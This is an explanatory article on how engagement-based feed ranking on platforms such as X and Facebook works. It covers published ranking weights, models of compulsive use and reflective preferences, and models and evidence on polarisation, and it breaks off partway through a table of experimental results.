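# How profit and political goals, combined with crude models of users, cause harm on social platforms

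## How feeds are ranked and what they assume about people

A recommender system is a program that selects the few items a particular person will see from more than anyone could look through. Music services, shops and news sites use recommender systems, as do social platforms, which use them to fill the feed, the scrolling list of posts that appears when someone opens the app. Most recommender systems work by finding patterns across users (people who liked this also liked that). *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) traces this approach to the collaborative filtering systems of the 1990s.

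The simplest feed is chronological. It lists posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first, and needs no recommender. In an algorithmic feed, a ranking system selects and orders the posts, often including some from accounts the person does not follow. The X app (called Twitter until 2023) opens on an algorithmic feed named "For You", and users can switch to one that draws only on the accounts they follow.

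Large platforms order their algorithmic feeds mainly by predicted engagement, meaning recorded actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Under this engagement-based ranking, a post rises in someone's feed when the system predicts that they will act on it. The result depends on the objective, meaning the quantity the system maximises or the wider goal its owner pursues through it. It also depends on the user model, the simplified description of a person that the platform uses to predict behaviour. Critics hold that commercial and political objectives, combined with a crude user model, have made public life angrier and more divided. Defenders say that people get what they choose. In 2022, Stray and colleagues called the evidence on polarisation mixed, and most of the large experiments came later.

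### One request for a feed

X is a convenient example because it has published much of its code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 release, traces a single request from start to finish.

When someone opens the app, the system first collects a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the person follows. To find the rest, one neural network turns the person's history into a long list of numbers, and another does the same for posts across the platform. The system then fetches the posts whose numbers are closest to the person's (PPC Land, 2026). Filters remove duplicates, posts that are too old, posts the person has already seen and posts from accounts they have blocked or muted.

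Next, a model estimates how this person would respond to each remaining candidate post. It makes about sixty estimates per post, including the chance that the person will like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, follow its author, or mute or report the author, and the number of seconds they will spend looking at it.

The system combines these predictions into one score per post, then adjusts it. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, which stops a prolific account from filling the screen. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. The system runs a final check for spam and rule-breaking on the 50 highest-scoring posts, selects 35 to show, and then inserts advertisements.

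Facebook works similarly. According to Meta's *Ranking and Content*, the system gathers recent posts from a person's friends, Pages and Groups, then uses thousands of signals to predict which the person will find most interesting.

### How predictions become a ranking

The step that matters most for everything else is the one that turns many predictions into one number. It is a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

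The model estimates the probability that a user will like or reply to a post, and people at the company decide how much weight each prediction gets. In 2023 Twitter published part of its code and a file listing such weights. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in their audit of X's later code, report that a reply had 27 times the weight of a like, or 150 times if the post's author then engaged with the reply.

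Suppose two posts compete for one place in a feed (the probabilities here are invented). The model gives a pleasant post a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, and an insult a 3% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. If a like is worth 1 point and a reply 27, the pleasant post scores 0.10 + 0.054 = 0.154 and the insult scores 0.03 + 0.27 = 0.30. The insult ranks first, although the person is more than three times as likely to like the pleasant post.

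Until August 2026, outsiders could do this calculation only with the 2023 figures. That month, X released the parameters it uses to weight each signal, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the weights as 0.5 for a like, about 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for a copied link. A reply was therefore worth 10 likes, down from 27 in the 2023 figures.

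| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, 2023 (reply = 27 likes) | Score, August 2026 (reply = 10 likes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 10% | 0.2% | 0.154 | 0.12 |
| Insulting | 3% | 1% | 0.30 | 0.13 |

The insult still wins, but barely. With these probabilities the order flips once a reply counts for less than 8.75 likes.

The table leaves out the actions that count against a post. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, a predicted tap on "not interested" had a weight of −43.2 in August, enough to offset 86 likes. The insult's lead under the August weights is worth a hundredth of a like, so an extra one-in-8,600 chance that the person taps "not interested" would erase it. Finding out how often hostile posts rank higher requires measuring real feeds, because the weights alone don't show it.

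The release gave reports a weight of −234. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that this weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will report the post, and that the formula doesn't count reports already made. People were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Large weights partly make up for how rare some actions are. Few people copy a link, so without a large multiplier that prediction would add little to the score compared with the chance of a like.

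The figures keep changing. Mick reports that by early December 2026 the figure for a like had risen to 0.708 and the one for "not interested" had changed to −55.72. YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook still kept their ranking systems proprietary when PPC Land compared them with X in January 2026. Outsiders cannot confirm that the code X published is the code it runs, a limit Bekavac and Mayer note for code releases in general.

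### Where engagement, profit and politics come in

Engagement enters most directly through the weights. X's August figures favour sharing and conversation over likes. X later raised the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other, apparently to encourage talk among acquaintances. Under that rule, again with a like at 1, the pleasant post scores 0.18 and the insult 0.43. A bonus for conversation therefore also rewards quarrels, unless something else in the system tells them apart.

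Advertising ties profit to engagement. Ads sit between posts, so people who scroll past more posts see more ads. Suppose a feed carries one ad after every five posts. Someone who reads 100 posts sees 20 ads, and a ranking change that keeps the same person reading for 120 posts gives the company four more to sell. Engagement also leaves a record of people's interests, which helps the company sell advertisers an audience likely to respond. Meta's advertising revenue reached $46.6 billion in the second quarter of 2025, a rise of 22% that PPC Land links partly to AI-driven advertising systems.

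Feed ranking is less closely tied to revenue than it looks. Stray and colleagues point out that selecting better content often does not directly increase revenue, and that subscription services care about keeping subscribers. Even companies that depend on advertising often rank posts and advertisements with separate systems that have different objectives. Some engaging material is also bad for advertising sales. X's final step sorts the ranked posts by whether they are safe for brands, and it can reorder ordinary posts so that advertisements appear only beside safe ones.

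A platform can also pursue profit by adjusting ranks directly, without relying on predicted engagement. In 2023, anyone could buy a blue checkmark with a subscription, and Twitter's code multiplied the scores of authors who had one by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 code no longer applied these boosts, although the ranking model still took the checkmark as an input. Such a multiplier is a hand-made boost, meaning that someone decides a class of authors or posts deserves more reach than the predictions would give it. Demotions are similar decisions to reduce reach. According to Mick, once X labels a post as an insult aimed at a person, it now keeps the post out of non-followers' For You feeds, so the insult in the example might today reach only its author's followers.

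The same tools can be used for political influence. An owner can add a multiplier to show certain accounts or topics to more people, or a filter to hide them. Governments can also ask for rules. X's code contains a filter written for Brazilian electoral law, which removes certain posts from recommendations around the country's 2026 elections. The existence of a hand-written political rule therefore doesn't show whether a platform is manipulating its feed or complying with the law.

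Outsiders can buy reach on a platform without access to its ranking code. In paid targeting, an advertiser sets a budget and chooses an audience by place, age or interest. The platform's advertising system then finds the people in that audience who are likely to respond. A political campaign can use the same tool as a shoe company, and can send different messages to different groups of voters.

Political slant can also arise without anyone deciding on it, because a model trained on engagement learns whatever patterns the engagement contains. If supporters of one party reply more often than others, the model will learn that, even if no line of code mentions a party. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* argues that two models trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than two models that share an algorithm but not their data.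 In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann and other experts judged a later release of X's code not very meaningful because AI fills most of the feed and the data behind it are unclear.

### What the user model leaves out

X's system has a sophisticated model of each user, which combines a learned representation of the person with a running history of their recent actions. But the information it uses is crude. Nearly all of it is behaviour, and the ranking score treats behaviour as a sign of what the person wants. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour revealed preferences. These often differ from stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked.

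Engagement data leaves out regret and lapses of self-control. A person who reads an argument for forty minutes and closes the app annoyed may leave much the same record as someone who enjoyed every minute. Revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose, works well for choices people stand by, but much less well when someone keeps scrolling past the point where they meant to stop.

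The ranking also doesn't account for why people engage. A reply may be thanks, a correction or a threat, but the 2023 weights counted each as 27 likes. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study by Ziv Epstein and colleagues that compared the stated values of 715 X users with the posts in their feeds. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to appear in the For You feed than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people also engaging with posts that anger them, which the system treats as interest.

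In November 2026, X added labels for posts that fish for replies. X says it does not count predicted replies when it ranks a post with such a label, but Mick could not confirm that this setting was on. Such a label would apply more readily to a post that says "reply if you agree" than to an insult that doesn't ask for replies.

The weighted sum includes only the predicted actions of the person viewing the feed. It has no term for other people a post affects, such as the target of an insult or a neighbour who lives with the consequences of a rumour. Stray and colleagues treat this as a tension between individual and societal values, and observe that individual values often work on a shorter timescale. Entertainment may satisfy someone tonight, while informative material may do more good over a year, and current designs handle long-term outcomes poorly.

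The feed also helps produce the behaviour that the ranking model later learns from. Someone who sees many political fights will reply to a few of them, and each reply raises the predicted chance that they will reply again. The data doesn't distinguish a taste the person brought to the platform from one the feed helped form.

Platforms do collect some stated preferences. X has a "not interested" button and sometimes places a survey in the twelfth slot of the feed. How much these responses affect the ranking depends on the weight the platform gives them.

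### Two kinds of polarisation

Researchers use "polarisation" for at least two things, and a feed could affect one without the other. Ideological polarisation is the distance between people's positions on political issues. Researchers measure it by asking people where they stand on issues such as taxes or immigration, placing the answers on a scale, and comparing the average positions of the two sides. Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing political side. Researchers usually measure it with the feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50, and a wider gap means more affective polarisation.

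A feed can change users' opinions without polarising them. If it shifted left-wing and right-wing users equally far to the right, it would have persuaded both groups, perhaps with large political consequences, but the distance between them would not change.

Studies use different questions and scales, so they often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people differ on an outcome. If the thermometer gap in a sample has an SD of 30 points, a feed change that narrows the average gap by 3 points has an effect of 0.1 SD. Researchers can then compare effects on the thermometer gap with effects on, say, a scale of policy views. An effect's size in SD does not show whether it matters, and the same 3 points would be 0.2 SD in a sample where people differed half as much.

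### From ranking to harm

The case against the platforms is that their goals and models of users change what people see, that this changes people's attitudes, and that the changed attitudes harm society, for example through political violence or a loss of trust in elections.

Exposure is the easiest part to measure. Researchers measure amplification, the extra exposure that a ranking system gives a post compared with a stated baseline, usually the chronological feed. If hostile posts made up 10% of someone's chronological feed and 15% of the algorithmic one, ranking would have amplified them by 50%. The baseline matters because a person who follows hostile accounts will see many hostile posts however the feed is ordered.

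A feed's effect on attitudes is harder to measure. People may scroll past a hostile post unmoved, or they may have disliked the other side before they saw it. The cleanest test is to assign people at random to different feeds and survey them afterwards. This measures how a feed affects its readers over weeks or months. It misses most of what happens when writers, publishers and politicians learn which posts spread and adjust what they write, because changing the feeds of a few thousand volunteers leaves their incentives in place.

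Harm to whole societies is the hardest kind to attribute to ranking, because countries that adopted social media also went through recessions, wars and changes in television and party politics. The effects of social media also depend on things other than ranking, such as how an app displays posts and what controls it offers. Stray and colleagues warn that it is difficult to separate the effects of a recommender from the effects of what users themselves create, read and share across several platforms. Social media could therefore do real damage to a country even if the order of posts in the feed caused only a small part of it.

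## Why more engagement can leave users worse off

Many people regret the time they spend on social platforms and go back anyway. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that this problem would remain even if a platform cared only about its users' happiness. The usual explanation is instead that platforms earn money from attention, so they have little reason to care whether users are happy.

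They compare the platform to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host sees the empty bowl, concludes that the guest loves chips, and refills it. But the guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. The host means well but makes things worse by treating what the guest did as evidence of what the guest wanted. A platform that ranks posts by predicted engagement makes the same inference, which is known as the revealed-preference assumption.

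### A user with two selves

The model splits a user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. The user sees items one at a time, and four quantities describe the session:

- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next item without deciding to.
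- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of what the user could have done elsewhere in the time one item takes.

The reflective self decides whether to open the app. After that, it can influence what the user does only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self.

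A session therefore has two phases. During the first, the reflective self still wants more. It has a 1 − q chance of being satisfied after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, just as it takes six throws of a die, on average, to get a six. Each item adds v and subtracts W, so the phase is worth (v − W)/(1 − q).

In the second phase the reflective self has had enough, but the user keeps going until an item fails to hook them. The chance of one extra item is p, the chance of a second is p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) extra items on average. These bring the reflective self nothing and cost W each. Adding the phases gives:

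expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9. The user then wants ten items on average. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more compulsive.

| p | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
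| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 (about 0.91) | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Above 10/11 | none | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A well-meaning platform can observe session length but not utility. It tries slightly more compulsive content, sees longer sessions, concludes that people are happier and makes the content more compulsive again. Sessions are longest at 20 items, when a visit is worth nothing to the user. If the platform goes one step further, the user quits. The platform can't see this coming in its data, because every earlier change looked like an improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with the fact that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

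This problem would remain even without the platform's business interests. A browser add-on that re-ranked someone's feed using only their past activity would have the same flaw.

### Why session data cannot tell good content from compulsive content

Starting from p = 0 in the table, the platform could lengthen the average session from 10 items to 11 in two ways. It could find content that people want more of, raising q from 0.9 to 10/11, which would raise the user's utility from 10 to 11. It could instead raise p to 0.5, which would lower utility to 9. An A/B test, which compares the behaviour of randomly chosen groups shown two versions of a feed, would show the same one-item gain in both cases.

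The full spread of session lengths would not help either, because swapping p and q leaves it unchanged in this model. A feed with q = 0.9, p = 0.5 and v = 2 and a feed with q = 0.5, p = 0.9 and v = 6 both produce sessions that average 11 items. The first gives the user ten items they want and one they don't, for a utility of 9, while the second gives them two items they want and nine they don't, for a utility of 1.

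Real platforms record far more behaviour than session length, but the extra data may not help. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural signals, especially in large volumes, over-represent fast emotional reactions.

Engagement can be a misleading measure even when nobody acts on impulse. Suppose a creator stretches a short tutorial over a long series, so that q rises to 0.95 while the value of each video falls to 1.4. With p at zero, the session doubles from 10 items to 20, and utility drops from 10 to 8. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it is either more compulsive or, like the tutorial, holds people longer while giving them less value per item.

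### What profit adds

Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave out profit to isolate the harm caused by the user model alone. A commercial platform that earned a fixed amount per item and knew all four quantities would choose p = 10/11 in the example above, knowingly picking the point that the well-meaning platform reaches by mistake. If the well-meaning platform also knew the quantities, it would cut p to zero, but the commercial platform would lose half its income by doing so.

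Users who have better things to do can restrain a commercial platform. Suppose half the users have W = 1 and half have W = 1.25. The second group quits once p passes 6/7, when sessions average 16 items. If the platform raises p to 10/11, the remaining users view 20 items each, which is only 10 per original user. A platform that earns money per item would therefore stop at p = 6/7, and the first group would keep a utility of 4.

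A well-meaning platform would do worse if it tracked only the average session length of people who still visit. That average would rise from 16 to 20, and the platform would take this as success even though half its users had left. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms track the number of active users alongside session length.

Some company experiments suggest that compulsive or low-quality content eventually costs platforms money too. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) summarise a workshop of 18 people, most of them from seven large platforms. They report that when YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group. Facebook removed several quality measures from the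 ranking for a random group of users. After a month those users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

Companies typically test a feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A company relying on such a test could have rejected YouTube's change and approved Facebook's, and lost users both times. Waiting for longer-term results would reduce the conflict between profit and users' welfare but not remove it, because people keep visiting a platform as long as they get something out of it, even if they could be getting much more.

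### The case for trusting what people do

The strongest evidence for engagement-based ranking is that people keep using feeds ranked this way. According to Cunningham and colleagues, several platforms have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it. In Twitter's comparison, users with the chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The ordinary feeds in these comparisons also used quality measures and other adjustments, so the differences can't be attributed to predicted engagement alone.

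Return visits are better evidence of a user's welfare than continued scrolling, because in the two-selves model the reflective self decides whether to visit. But a return visit shows only that the user expects a utility above zero, not how large it is. At p = 0.9, for example, the user in the table returns for a utility of 1 when 10 was possible.

Personalisation based on behaviour can benefit users. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings gave consumers substantially more value than showing everyone the same bestseller ranking, although some consumers gained much more than others. The result may not apply to social media feeds, because people usually think more when shopping than when scrolling.

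Asking people what they want also has problems. They may not answer honestly, and the wording of a question can change the answer, as Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) rejects simply replacing behaviour with stated preferences, because people often cannot explain their own intuitive choices. Surveys also produce very little data, so a platform has to predict most people's answers. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for roughly 4% of the variation.

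There is also a philosophical objection to favouring the reflective self. Someone who plans an evening of documentaries but watches comedies may have been wrong about themselves when they made the plan. Franklin and colleagues observe that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. They also cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that inferring both what a person wants and how rationally they pursue it from their behaviour requires an assumption about values. That result also counts against revealed preference, because "people choose what they want" is such an assumption.

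More engagement can also benefit users, as in an example from Kleinberg and colleagues where more gripping content is also more enjoyable. Using the earlier numbers, let v = 2 + p. As p rises from 0 to about 0.68, sessions grow from 10 items to about 12 and utility grows from 10 to nearly 15. Past that point, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls, reaching zero at about 29.5 items, so maximising engagement would eventually undo all the benefit to this user.

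They also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare when none of the available content is very compulsive and all of it is about equally valuable. They call such content salad, as opposed to chips. Critics and defenders of engagement-based ranking therefore disagree partly about an empirical question, namely how much of a real feed is salad.

### What the model leaves out

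In the model, a user's reflective self knows what an average visit will be worth and stays away when that value is negative. Real people can misjudge the value, or open an app out of habit before they have thought about it. They could then keep visiting even when visits leave them worse off, so the model may understate the harm.

The model assumes that each item comes from the same fixed mixture, that the feed does not adapt during a session, and that the user doesn't change. But people form habits, and Franklin and colleagues argue that behaviour creates preferences as well as reflecting them. If months of compulsive content teach someone to want more of it, their reflective self is no longer a fixed standard for judging the feed. The assumption that interest ends at a random moment seems harmless, because the modelled user behaved in much the same way when Kleinberg and colleagues tried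 a version in which interest fades steadily.

The model concerns individual welfare and does not by itself predict polarisation. It describes one person, who has no political opinions or opponents. Cat videos could have a high p and partisan news a low one. A feed that gave people exactly what they wanted on reflection could still divide a country if they wanted to hear only from their own side. Predicting polarisation from engagement requires further assumptions about which posts hook people and how those posts change their views.

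### Inferring what people want on reflection

Several of the remedies Kleinberg and colleagues propose use a little extra information to interpret the behavioural data. A platform could ask people how long they meant to stay. In the table, someone at p = 0.9 would say ten items, but the log would show nineteen. The platform could also suggest a break. People who still want more will continue, while people who were only hooked have a chance to leave, so many departures right after a break suggest that the content is compulsive. Autoplay removes a stopping point, so if it increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than the viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more compulsive.

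In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta use the timing of return visits to estimate separately what grips a person and what they find useful. They assume that every visit temporarily raises the chance of another, and that this effect fades quickly after a merely gripping visit but lasts longer after a useful one. In most of their simulations, less than 2% of the effect of a gripping visit remains after one unit of time, compared with 37% for a useful visit. They get the two estimates by fitting both patterns to a person's visits.

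The method is proven to work with enough data if the two pushes fade at different speeds and some technical conditions hold. When the speeds were equal, it could not separate the two selves. All the tests used synthetic data, and one used about a million simulated sessions for a single user, which would take a real person about 700 years at four visits a day. The paper's proposed remedy is for a platform to pool data from people who behave alike. The method also omits long-term addiction, where return visits would be most misleading because people keep returning to something that does them no good.

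Ratings can also help show whether people value what they choose. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) separates an item's enrichment, or its real value to the person, from its temptation, or its immediate appeal. The paper assumes that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. If a person keeps choosing videos that they then rate poorly, the gap between their choices and ratings reveals temptation.

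Their method also considers what the person would do instead of watching a video. As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone gives enrichment a quarter of the weight when choosing and temptation the rest, and would otherwise gamble online, which has an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 7. Gambling then scores 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.5, so the person watches a recommended video only if it scores higher.

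| Recommendation | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Result | Enrichment gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | Gambles | 1 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | Watches | 6 |
| Cat video | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | Watches | 2 |

Suppose a platform can show someone a documentary, a science show or a cat video, and the person will leave to gamble if the item isn't tempting enough. If the system recommends the most enriching item, the documentary, the person leaves. A system that maximises clicks shows the cat video, which is slightly better for the person than gambling. The best choice is the science show, which is just tempting enough to keep them on the platform. In simulations, Anwar and colleagues found that click-based recommendations beat ratings-based ones when the alternatives off the platform were worse. Their method beat both, but it needs an estimate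 of how enriching those alternatives are, which a platform would have to get from surveys.

They then tried the approach on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. They had to simulate the clicks because the collection doesn't record which films people were offered and chose. They say the approach suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Facebook, where people take in a post almost as soon as they see it.

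Users can also try to train the algorithm. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose reflective self decides whether to open an item and whose impulsive self decides how long to stay. If tempting videos hold the user for ten minutes and worthwhile ones for four, the user must refuse tempting videos more than 60% of the time before an algorithm that maximises viewing time does better by showing the worthwhile ones. Each refusal gives up some enjoyment now for a better feed later, so the effort is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. Shirali shows that a signal requiring a little extra effort, such as an additional click to register disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead they must look.

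*Compass* (2026) describes a system that does more of this work. It asks people about their reflective preferences while they watch relevant videos, stores the answers on a page they can edit, and keeps correcting the feed when their behaviour pulls it away from those preferences. Such tools depend on people using them, and the workshop participants reported that few people use controls over ranking, though the choices of those who use them agree well with surveys and measures of quality.

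Asking people what they want to prefer can improve recommendations, at least in an experiment. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, gave 6,488 people recommendations based either on their actual preferences or on the preferences they ideally wanted to have. Recommendations based on ideal preferences drew somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off, thought their time better spent and were willing to pay more for the service. A subscription business could profit from that willingness to pay, while a business that sells advertisements by the view would first notice the drop in clicks.

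## Models of how ranking polarises a population

Unlike the two-selves model, models of polarisation include politics and many people. In these models, polarisation arises in three ways. Extreme users may share more than moderate ones, so the ranking passes their choices on to everyone else. A recommender may gain by changing what people like. Or a platform's owner may want a political result and choose who sees which posts in order to get it.

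### When extreme users share the most

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models a platform where people look for news about a question with a true answer, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each person starts with an opinion and each article takes a position. Opinions and positions both follow a bell curve centred on the truth, so most are nearly right and the extremes on either side are wrong.

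People arrive one at a time and see a ranked list of articles. They can tell which side an article is on, but not how extreme it is until they open it. Each person clicks one article. Articles near the top get more clicks, and most people prefer their own side. After reading the article, a person may like or share it, but only if its position is close to their own opinion.

The model also assumes that people with extreme opinions like and share more. In its simplest version, the chance that someone is willing to like or share at all is

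chance = 1 − e^(−z²/2)

where z is the person's distance from the centre in standard deviations. That gives 0% for someone exactly at the centre, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

The ranking rule adds 1 to an article's popularity for each click, or 1 + η if the person then likes or shares the article, where η (eta) is a weight the platform chooses. The platform sorts the list by popularity before the next person arrives. Over many visits, an article's popularity becomes roughly proportional to 1 + ηh, where h is the number of likes and shares it gets per click.

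Suppose 2% of the people who click a moderate article like or share it, and 10% of those who click an extreme one do (these numbers are invented). With η at 0, the two articles are equally popular. With η at 5, the moderate article scores 1.1 and the extreme one 1.5. With η at 100, they score 3 and 11. The extreme article moves up the list, where moderate readers also click on it.

Germano and colleagues prove that raising η increases three things together:

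- Engagement, the total of clicks, likes and shares, rises because extreme users find more articles they are willing to share. Moderates rarely shared anyway, so the platform loses little from them.
- Misinformation, the average distance between the truth and what people click, rises because the truth lies in the middle.
- Polarisation, the gap between what the two sides click, rises because each side reads articles further from the centre.

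In the simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8 and misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 on the model's scale. Nobody in the model wants this outcome, and the supply of articles is balanced. People also see more extreme articles from the other side, which could make their opponents look more extreme than they are.

The result depends on who shares articles. If everyone is equally likely to share, a higher η favours articles near the centre, because most people are there. In that case, polarisation fell from 1.8 to 1.3 and misinformation from 2.4 to 1.7. Germano and colleagues defend their assumption about who shares political news with a 2015 study by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic of more than 10 million American Facebook users. Shares of political news clustered at the two ideological extremes, while shares of sport and entertainment did not. The same ranking rule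 could therefore be harmful for political news but beneficial for restaurant reviews.

The finding on misinformation also depends on the truth being in the middle. When Germano and colleagues moved the truth far to one side, a higher η could bring readers closer to it. The model's "polarisation" describes what people read, and it becomes polarisation of opinion only if people's opinions move towards what they read.

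The platform can also personalise results by keeping a separate ranking for each side and discounting or ignoring the other side's clicks. This raises engagement and polarisation even when everyone shares equally. It has little effect on misinformation, because it mostly replaces a click on one side with a click equally far from the truth on the other.

### Taxing likes and shares

Germano and colleagues propose an "engagement tax", which the platform, not its users, would pay on each like or share. The platform would then have less to gain from a high η. The government would only need to count likes and shares, without judging which posts are false or dictating a ranking formula.

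They conclude that the platform would lower η as the tax rose, but their formula implies a more abrupt response. Everyone in the model clicks exactly one article, so the number of clicks never changes. If the platform values a like or share at 1 and pays a tax of τ on it, then

profit = clicks + (1 − τ) × (likes and shares)

The platform still profits from each like and share when the tax is below 1, so it keeps η high. Above 1, it loses money on each one and sets η to zero. For η to fall gradually as the tax rises, the formula would need another factor, such as advertisers who pay less as the feed becomes more extreme.

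A tax on all content would also discourage the sharing that helps people find good restaurants. Germano and colleagues suggest charging more for political or health content, but then someone has to decide what counts as political. They also note that a platform might respond by personalising more, which would bring back some of the polarisation.

### Facebook's 2018 change as a test

In January 2018 Facebook began giving more weight to comments, shares and reactions, and less to passive behaviour such as clicks. It called the new goal "meaningful social interactions", and its internal papers describe how the scoring worked. In the model, this change in weights amounts to raising η.

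Germano and colleagues looked for an effect in opinion surveys from Italy and the United States. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed group over the same period. The estimates below come from the versions with the most controls.

| Outcome | Exposed group | Comparison group | Responses | Estimated effect | Effect in SD |
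|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moderate position, Italy | People who use the internet to form political opinions | People who do not | 26,558 | 4.6 percentage points | 0.10 |
| Affective polarisation, Italy | Same | Same | 14,837 | 0.067 on an index | 0.12 |
| Non-moderate position, US | Facebook users | Users of other social media | 11,234 | 7.2 percentage points | 0.19 |

The paper's text gives the effect on affective polarisation as about 0.9 of a standard deviation. That appears to be a slip, because the estimate of 0.067 and the standard deviation of 0.57 in its table give an effect of about 0.12 standard deviations. The Italian index is based on how likely people say they are to vote for each party, rather than on a feeling thermometer, and it rises when they strongly favour some parties over others.

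The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook, and internet use is only a rough stand-in because about 60% of Italians used Facebook. Italy's general election in March 2018 also makes the update's effect harder to isolate, because the rise in non-moderate positions became detectable at around that time, in the third month after the update. When Germano and colleagues left out January to March and used answers from April to December, the estimate was 5 points. This excludes the campaign, but the remaining answers could still reflect its aftermath, which people who follow politics online may have experienced differently from people who watch television.

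The American comparison identifies Facebook users directly, but the survey asked about social media only six times between January 2016 and July 2019, so there are few points for checking whether the two groups were already moving apart. When the analysis was limited to surveys from August 2017 to July 2018, the estimate stayed near 8 points but was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. If moderates were more likely to leave Facebook during 2018, the remaining users would also look more extreme, even if nobody had changed their mind.

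The surveys did not record what anyone saw in their feed. The update also gave less weight to reactions from people outside a user's circle of friends, so even if it did have an effect, that effect might come partly from personalisation. The results fit the model, but they are weak evidence that the higher weight on sharing caused the change.

Later experiments on Facebook changed people's feeds without detectably changing their political attitudes. Germano and colleagues reply that those experiments lasted only three months and covered a small fraction of users. If a few thousand volunteers get a different feed, everyone else's likes and shares still determine which posts become popular. The reply is reasonable, but it means that the most reliable kind of experiment cannot easily test the theory.

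### Rankings that update with people's clicks

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can change the ranking for every participant. For *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, including Germano and Gómez, built a small news site and recruited Americans to use it. Participants gave their position on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. For each topic, they saw ten articles about a single event, two from each of five political positions from far left to far right. They clicked one, read it, and reported whether they would like it, share it, both or neither.

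In the first experiment, 432 people saw lists of articles in random order, to measure how people behave before any feedback. An article was about 1.09 times as likely to get a click as the one just below it, so the top article was about twice as likely to get a click as the bottom one. People preferred articles that matched their own political position. After clicking, about half of those on the far left and 47% of those on the far right said they would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of everyone else.

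This confirms that extreme users share more, but the difference is much smaller than in the theoretical model, where someone at the exact centre never shares. The model may therefore exaggerate the effect of a higher weight on sharing alone. Simulations based on the measured behaviour also suggest this, because personalisation increases both extremism and polarisation more than the weight on sharing does.

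In the second experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed as participants clicked. Some saw a shared ranking that counted only clicks. Others saw a ranking for their own political side, in which a click followed by a like or share counted 101 times as much as a click alone. The table gives average list positions, where 1 is the top.

| Articles | Shared ranking, clicks only | Left-wing users' ranking | Right-wing users' ranking |
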